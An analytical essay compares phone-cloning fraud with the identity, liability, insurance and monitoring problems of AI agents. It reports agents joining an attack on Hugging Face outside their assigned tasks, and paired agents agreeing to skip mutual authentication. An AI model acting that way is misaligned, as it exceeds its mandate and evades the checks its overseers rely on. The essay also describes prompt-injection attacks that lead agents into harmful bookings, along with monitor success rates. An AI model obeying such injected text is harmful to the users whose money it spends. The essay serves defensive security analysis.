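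Payment rules protect consumers better. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorized credit card use to $50, and the major card networks usually reduce it to zero. If a thief stole the travel agent's payment token and bought a flight, the woman from Ohio would have a strong claim. But if a malicious web page tricked her genuine agent into buying the wrong flight, her bank could argue that she had authorized the agent to buy. She might then have to pursue the travel company.

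Debit cards and bank transfers carry more risk. Under federal rules, a payment generally doesn't count as unauthorized if the customer gave her card or access code to the person who made the payment, unless she had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's instructions. This rule could apply to a travel company that holds her bank login. Businesses get less protection. When a thief sends a wire transfer with a company's stolen credentials, the company may bear the loss if the bank followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the two had agreed on.

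Shops usually bear the cost of fraudulent online card purchases. If the shop uses the card networks' extra identity check, the bank that issued the card usually bears the loss instead. The networks used a similar incentive to promote chip cards in the United States. From October 2015, the cost of many counterfeit-card purchases fell on whichever side, shop or bank, hadn't adopted the chip.

Airlines and agent operators could make a similar agreement about tokens. An airline that accepted a copyable token from an agent that could have used one bound to a key would bear the loss if the token were stolen. If the agent operator supported only copyable tokens, the operator would bear the loss. Each company would then have a reason to upgrade first. Card networks can impose rules like this through their contracts, but a small hotel and an unfamiliar agent on the open web may have no contract with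 each other. Google's AP2 mandates, which are signed records of what a customer approved, could help settle disputes, but they don't establish who pays when someone steals the agent's credentials.

Insurance covers only some of the losses. Cyber policies commonly pay for investigating and recovering from a break-in, but many set a lower limit for money that an employee was tricked into sending. A policy written with employees in mind may not make clear whether it covers an AI agent that was tricked in the same way. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. These exclusions don't automatically affect a company's separate cyber policy, so the company has to check both.

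Insurance can also weaken the incentive to fight fraud. According to Gregson, Senator Jon Kyl said in 1998 that financial companies were reluctant to pursue identity thieves because insurance covered the companies' losses. Insurers can counter this by charging customers with poor security more. Many already ask applicants whether they use two-factor authentication, and could also ask whether their AI agents use shared keys. To set fair prices, insurers would need data on how often thieves misuse agents' credentials and how much money is lost, which nobody appears to have published.

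## Where does the comparison between phones and AI agents break down?

The comparison works best for stolen credentials, such as a copied API key, and less well when a genuine agent uses its own credentials.

### A genuine agent can do the wrong thing

A phone connects the call its holder dials, whereas an AI agent chooses its actions after reading text, some of it from strangers. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026), a paper on testing agents, explains that an agent has no structural way to separate its instructions from the material it retrieves.

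Suppose the travel company's agent reads a web page with text that gets the model to book an overpriced room. The software around the model signs the booking request with the agent's real key. The hotel checks the signature, the token's expiry date and the $1,500 limit, and finds nothing wrong. Those checks can show who sent the request and whether the permission covers it, but not why the agent sent it.

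The closest telecom parallel to an AI agent is the customer service representative in a SIM swap. She had a genuine login and the authority to move phone numbers, so authenticating her more strictly wouldn't have stopped the caller who talked her into misusing both.

Some models now resist prompt injection well, though none is immune. Anthropic reports that Gray Swan, a security company, tested several companies' models against 1,804 known attacks. Given 15 attempts, an attacker succeeded 1.0 percent of the time against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. The rate was 9.2 percent for the best model from another company and between 24 and 53 percent for most of the others. Attackers who adapt to their target can succeed much more often than those who use a fixed set of attacks.

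In tests, a single prompt injection attempt against Fable 5.1 succeeded one time in 1,000, while a phone cloner guessing an 18-bit answer had one chance in 262,144. An attacker can also leave the same text where many agents will read it. If 50,000 agents read it and the test rate held in the real world, about 50 of the attacks would succeed. The cloner's odds followed from the length of the answer, but the prompt injection rate is a measurement that a new attack could change.

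An agent can also pursue an aim that nobody gave it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned tasks. Perfect identification might help investigators work out afterwards which agents took part, but it doesn't reveal an agent's aims beforehand.

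This difference makes agents harder to secure than phones, and better credentials can't remove it.

### When two copies are normal

If two phones used the same identity, the operator knew something was wrong. But *AI Identity* points out that one agent may legitimately run as thousands of instances at once. If an airline sees the same agent in Virginia and Frankfurt within a second, that alone is not evidence of fraud.

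Sharing a key also weakens usage profiling. Suppose one instance makes 100 requests an hour on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of 30. A thief who copies its key and makes another 100 requests pushes the total more than three standard deviations above the average, which should trigger an alarm. Now suppose 400 instances share the key and vary independently. Together they average 40,000 requests an hour, with a standard deviation of

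30 × √400 = 600

The thief's 100 requests are now only a sixth of a standard deviation, far too few to notice.

Agents also behave less consistently than most programs. The same instruction can lead to different actions each time, and *AI Identity* concludes that behaviour can't serve as a sign of identity. I think that is too strong, because profiling can still catch actions outside an agent's job. An agent that books travel doesn't need to read payroll records, however much its methods vary.

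Giving each instance its own key solves much of the problem. The agent operator can compare the keys in use with its record of the instances it started, and a key that matches none of them is suspicious. A counter like the one in later mobile phones also becomes useful again, because one instance shouldn't be counting in two places. The counter may still cause false alarms when the operator restarts an instance from a saved copy. Unless hardware prevents copying, a thief can also copy a key and use it before the real instance does.

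*AI Identity* cites figures showing that only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as having identities of their own, and that 45.6 percent use shared API keys.

They would also have to decide what counts as one agent. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on agents and blockchains, argues that an agent's uniqueness has to depend on its model, its operator and its declared capabilities. By that definition, 400 identical instances are one agent. This works for an airline deciding whether to trust the travel company, but it doesn't help the airline find a clone.

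Even an agent's model can change during a task. In Gray Swan's test, safety filters sent 23 percent of Fable 5.1's runs to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. An airline that had approved an agent because of its model could be dealing with a different model while the agent's credentials stayed the same.

Copying makes theft harder to detect but recovery easier. An agent operator can delete a compromised instance and start a clean one in seconds, whereas a customer with a cloned phone had to get it reprogrammed. But if the fault is in the model or in instructions that all instances share, the new instance will have it too.

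### Nobody licenses an agent

Mobile operators needed licences to use the airwaves, and regulators could fine them. Their trade associations could organise a shared standard or a list of stolen handsets. By contrast, anyone with a computer can put an AI agent on the internet.

That openness affects even the protocols designed for agents. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) criticises MCP's use of automatic registration, which let any program sign itself up with a service and receive credentials. This made joining easy but produced large numbers of anonymous clients with valid credentials and no accountable owner.

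Consumers' agents are especially difficult to authenticate. A company can give its own agents identities and inspect their logs. But in their blog post for NIST, Fisher and Galluzzo note that a company has little or no control over the identities of its customers' agents. They add that it may be unable to tell an agent from a person if the customer has shared her password. The first project that Booth and colleagues propose excludes consumers' agents, so its results may not apply to the small hotel in Lisbon.

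Governments can't easily fill the gap, because they disagree about the purpose of regulating AI identity. China requires labels that trace AI-generated content to the system that produced it, while Japan relies on voluntary guidelines. *AI Identity* found no jurisdiction that had settled who is liable when an autonomous agent acts outside its mandate.

This difference also works against agents, but the phone system's institutions are easy to overrate. Licensed operators rented out their Global Titles, and the FCC was slow to remove companies that broke its rules. On the internet, private companies can do part of a regulator's job. Card networks, cloud providers and AI companies set terms for their customers and can cut them off, often faster than a government could. But some compete with the businesses they would police.

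### The cryptography already exists

Early mobile operators had to wait years for challenge-response authentication, and then for customers to replace old phones. Agent developers can use well-tested signatures, short-lived certificates and bound tokens from the start. When they find a weakness, they can usually update software instead of replacing hardware.

*AI Identity* reports that Block, a payments company, already uses SPIFFE and OAuth in production alongside WIMSE, a newer effort to carry a program's identity through a series of services.

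This is the only difference that clearly favours agents, and many developers aren't taking advantage of it. Fisher and Galluzzo write that early deployments put features and quick results ahead of security. A long-lived key is often the fastest way to get a prototype running. They argue that the secure method also has to be the easy one, at least for consumers.

Authentication can also fail if an agent's model decides whether to use the cryptography. *Toward Web 4.0* describes an experiment by Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues in which pairs of agents were supposed to authenticate each other but occasionally agreed not to. A SIM card can't decide to skip a challenge. Developers can make agents equally reliable by having ordinary software refuse any unauthenticated connection.

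### Should agents use existing identity systems?

In *Pindrop Comment on NIST NCCoE Concept Paper*, Khoury and Cerda strongly support NIST's proposal to build on existing standards. They write on behalf of Pindrop, a voice security company.

South gives the best case for using existing identity standards with AI agents. An agent that contacts an outside service is a client program much like any other, so years of experience with OAuth and OpenID Connect apply. If each AI company invented its own identity system instead, developers would have to connect to each one separately, and each system would have its own weaknesses.

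Engineers are also extending the old standards to cover what agents need:

- *Rich Authorization Requests* let a token describe a specific permission, such as one hotel room in Lisbon for up to $600.
- *On-behalf-of tokens* name the user and the agent separately, so the airline can tell that software is acting for the woman.
- *Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication* sends a request for approval to the user's phone, even if she logged out hours ago.

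South acknowledges that OAuth works best inside one organisation while the user is present. It may fall short when agents cross between organisations, work long after the user has left, or serve a group whose members have different permissions.

People who want new infrastructure think these limits come from the design. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026), a thesis, argues that current systems assume a person who gives explicit consent and presents credentials by hand. *AI Identity* makes the strongest claim, that identity for agents needs a design "from first principles". OAuth assumes that permission passes only once, from a user to a program that contacts one service, but agents pass work along a chain. Even if a token could record the whole chain, services have no common vocabulary for comparing permissions. A hotel's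 software can't determine whether one company's "manage trip" is broader or narrower than another's "book rooms", so it can't check that the permission narrowed along the chain.

SpruceID's *Comments on Concept Paper* (2026), the response from Spruce Systems, offers a more concrete alternative based on *verifiable credentials*, which are signed statements that the holder keeps and shows to whoever needs them. For the Lisbon trip, the exchange might work like this:

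1. The travel company gives its agent a lasting identity and a key.
2. The woman signs a credential that lets the agent book a room for certain dates and up to a certain price.
3. The agent shows the credential to the hotel and proves that it holds the matching key.
4. The hotel checks the signatures itself, without an account or a live connection to the travel company.

The hotel still has to decide whose signatures to trust. SpruceID proposes shared registries for this, but somebody would have to run them. SpruceID sells this technology, so it has an interest in the outcome, just as the OpenID Foundation has an interest in the standards it maintains.

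A commenter from the company Hushmesh, responding to NIST's blog post, also argues that in existing systems an agent's identity is only as reliable as the staff, computers and key management of the company that runs it. When agents from several companies work together, the relying party has to trust all of those companies, usually without being able to inspect any of them. Hushmesh is working on an alternative that would make these dependencies verifiable.

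Supporters of decentralised identity and of enterprise standards disagree less than their slogans suggest. SpruceID says verifiable credentials can complement OAuth and SPIFFE. In *Re*, a response to NIST, astral100 (2026) asks for decentralised identifiers on open networks but calls NIST's focus on enterprise standards "well-founded". *AI Identity* rates SPIFFE as ready for production and OAuth as a partial solution.

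I think the existing standards are the right choice inside a company, where they already work and the alternative is often a shared key. A new identity system is easiest to justify when permission crosses several organisations. The unpredictability of AI models is the weakest reason to build one, because a new system couldn't predict a model's next action either.

SpruceID suggests that NIST test OAuth and verifiable credentials side by side for security, overhead and ability to scale. That would provide better evidence than supporters of either approach have now.

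### Limits and monitoring

Some people think the main danger is one that the argument about identity systems misses: an attacker can use a genuine agent as a tool. If so, limiting what the agent can do and noticing when it misbehaves may matter more than verifying its identity. SpruceID compares prompt injection to the fake faces and fingerprints people use to try to fool biometric scanners. Designers of those scanners expect some fakes to get through and plan to limit the damage.

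A spending limit can reduce the expected loss even if the agent is just as easy to fool. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of falling for a malicious page during a trip. If it can spend the $20,000 in the woman's bank account, her expected loss is up to $200. If a payment service enforces a $1,500 limit, her expected loss is up to $15. Without the limit, the model's developer would have to reduce the risk from 1 percent to 0.075 percent to get the same improvement.

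Permission limits have gaps, however. Another reader told NIST that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. A $1,500 limit doesn't prevent a bad $1,400 booking. Fisher and Galluzzo warn that an agent may also get around strict limits by exploiting a vulnerability or finding credentials somebody left behind. And an agent that works through a person's own browser and login may have all of that person's permissions, so the website has no narrower limits to enforce.

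Asking a person to approve every step is a poor substitute, because people who get constant requests start approving them without reading them. Some AI companies are developing "flight plans", which let the user approve a series of actions in advance.

Monitoring helps, but its quality varies. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested defences on a set of cases where attacks often succeeded. General-purpose safety filters reduced the attack success rate only from 58 percent to about 44 percent. Stricter instructions to the agent reduced it to 14 percent, but in some cases made the agent worse at its real task. Many of the models in the study were older or small.

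Anthropic's more specialised monitoring, which inspects material before the model acts on it, did better in a severe test. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios and then gave it 200 attempts at each. Monitoring reduced the attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57 to 13 percent of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, compared with 38 without monitoring. Without monitoring, all the successful attacks came when the older fallback model was answering.

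Limits and monitoring matter more than identity against prompt injection, but identity matters at least as much against a stolen key, since binding the key to hardware can stop a thief from using it elsewhere. Limits and monitoring also depend on identity. A service can't enforce one agent's spending limit if it can't distinguish that agent from the others, and an operator can't tell which instance to stop if the alarm is about a key that 400 instances share.
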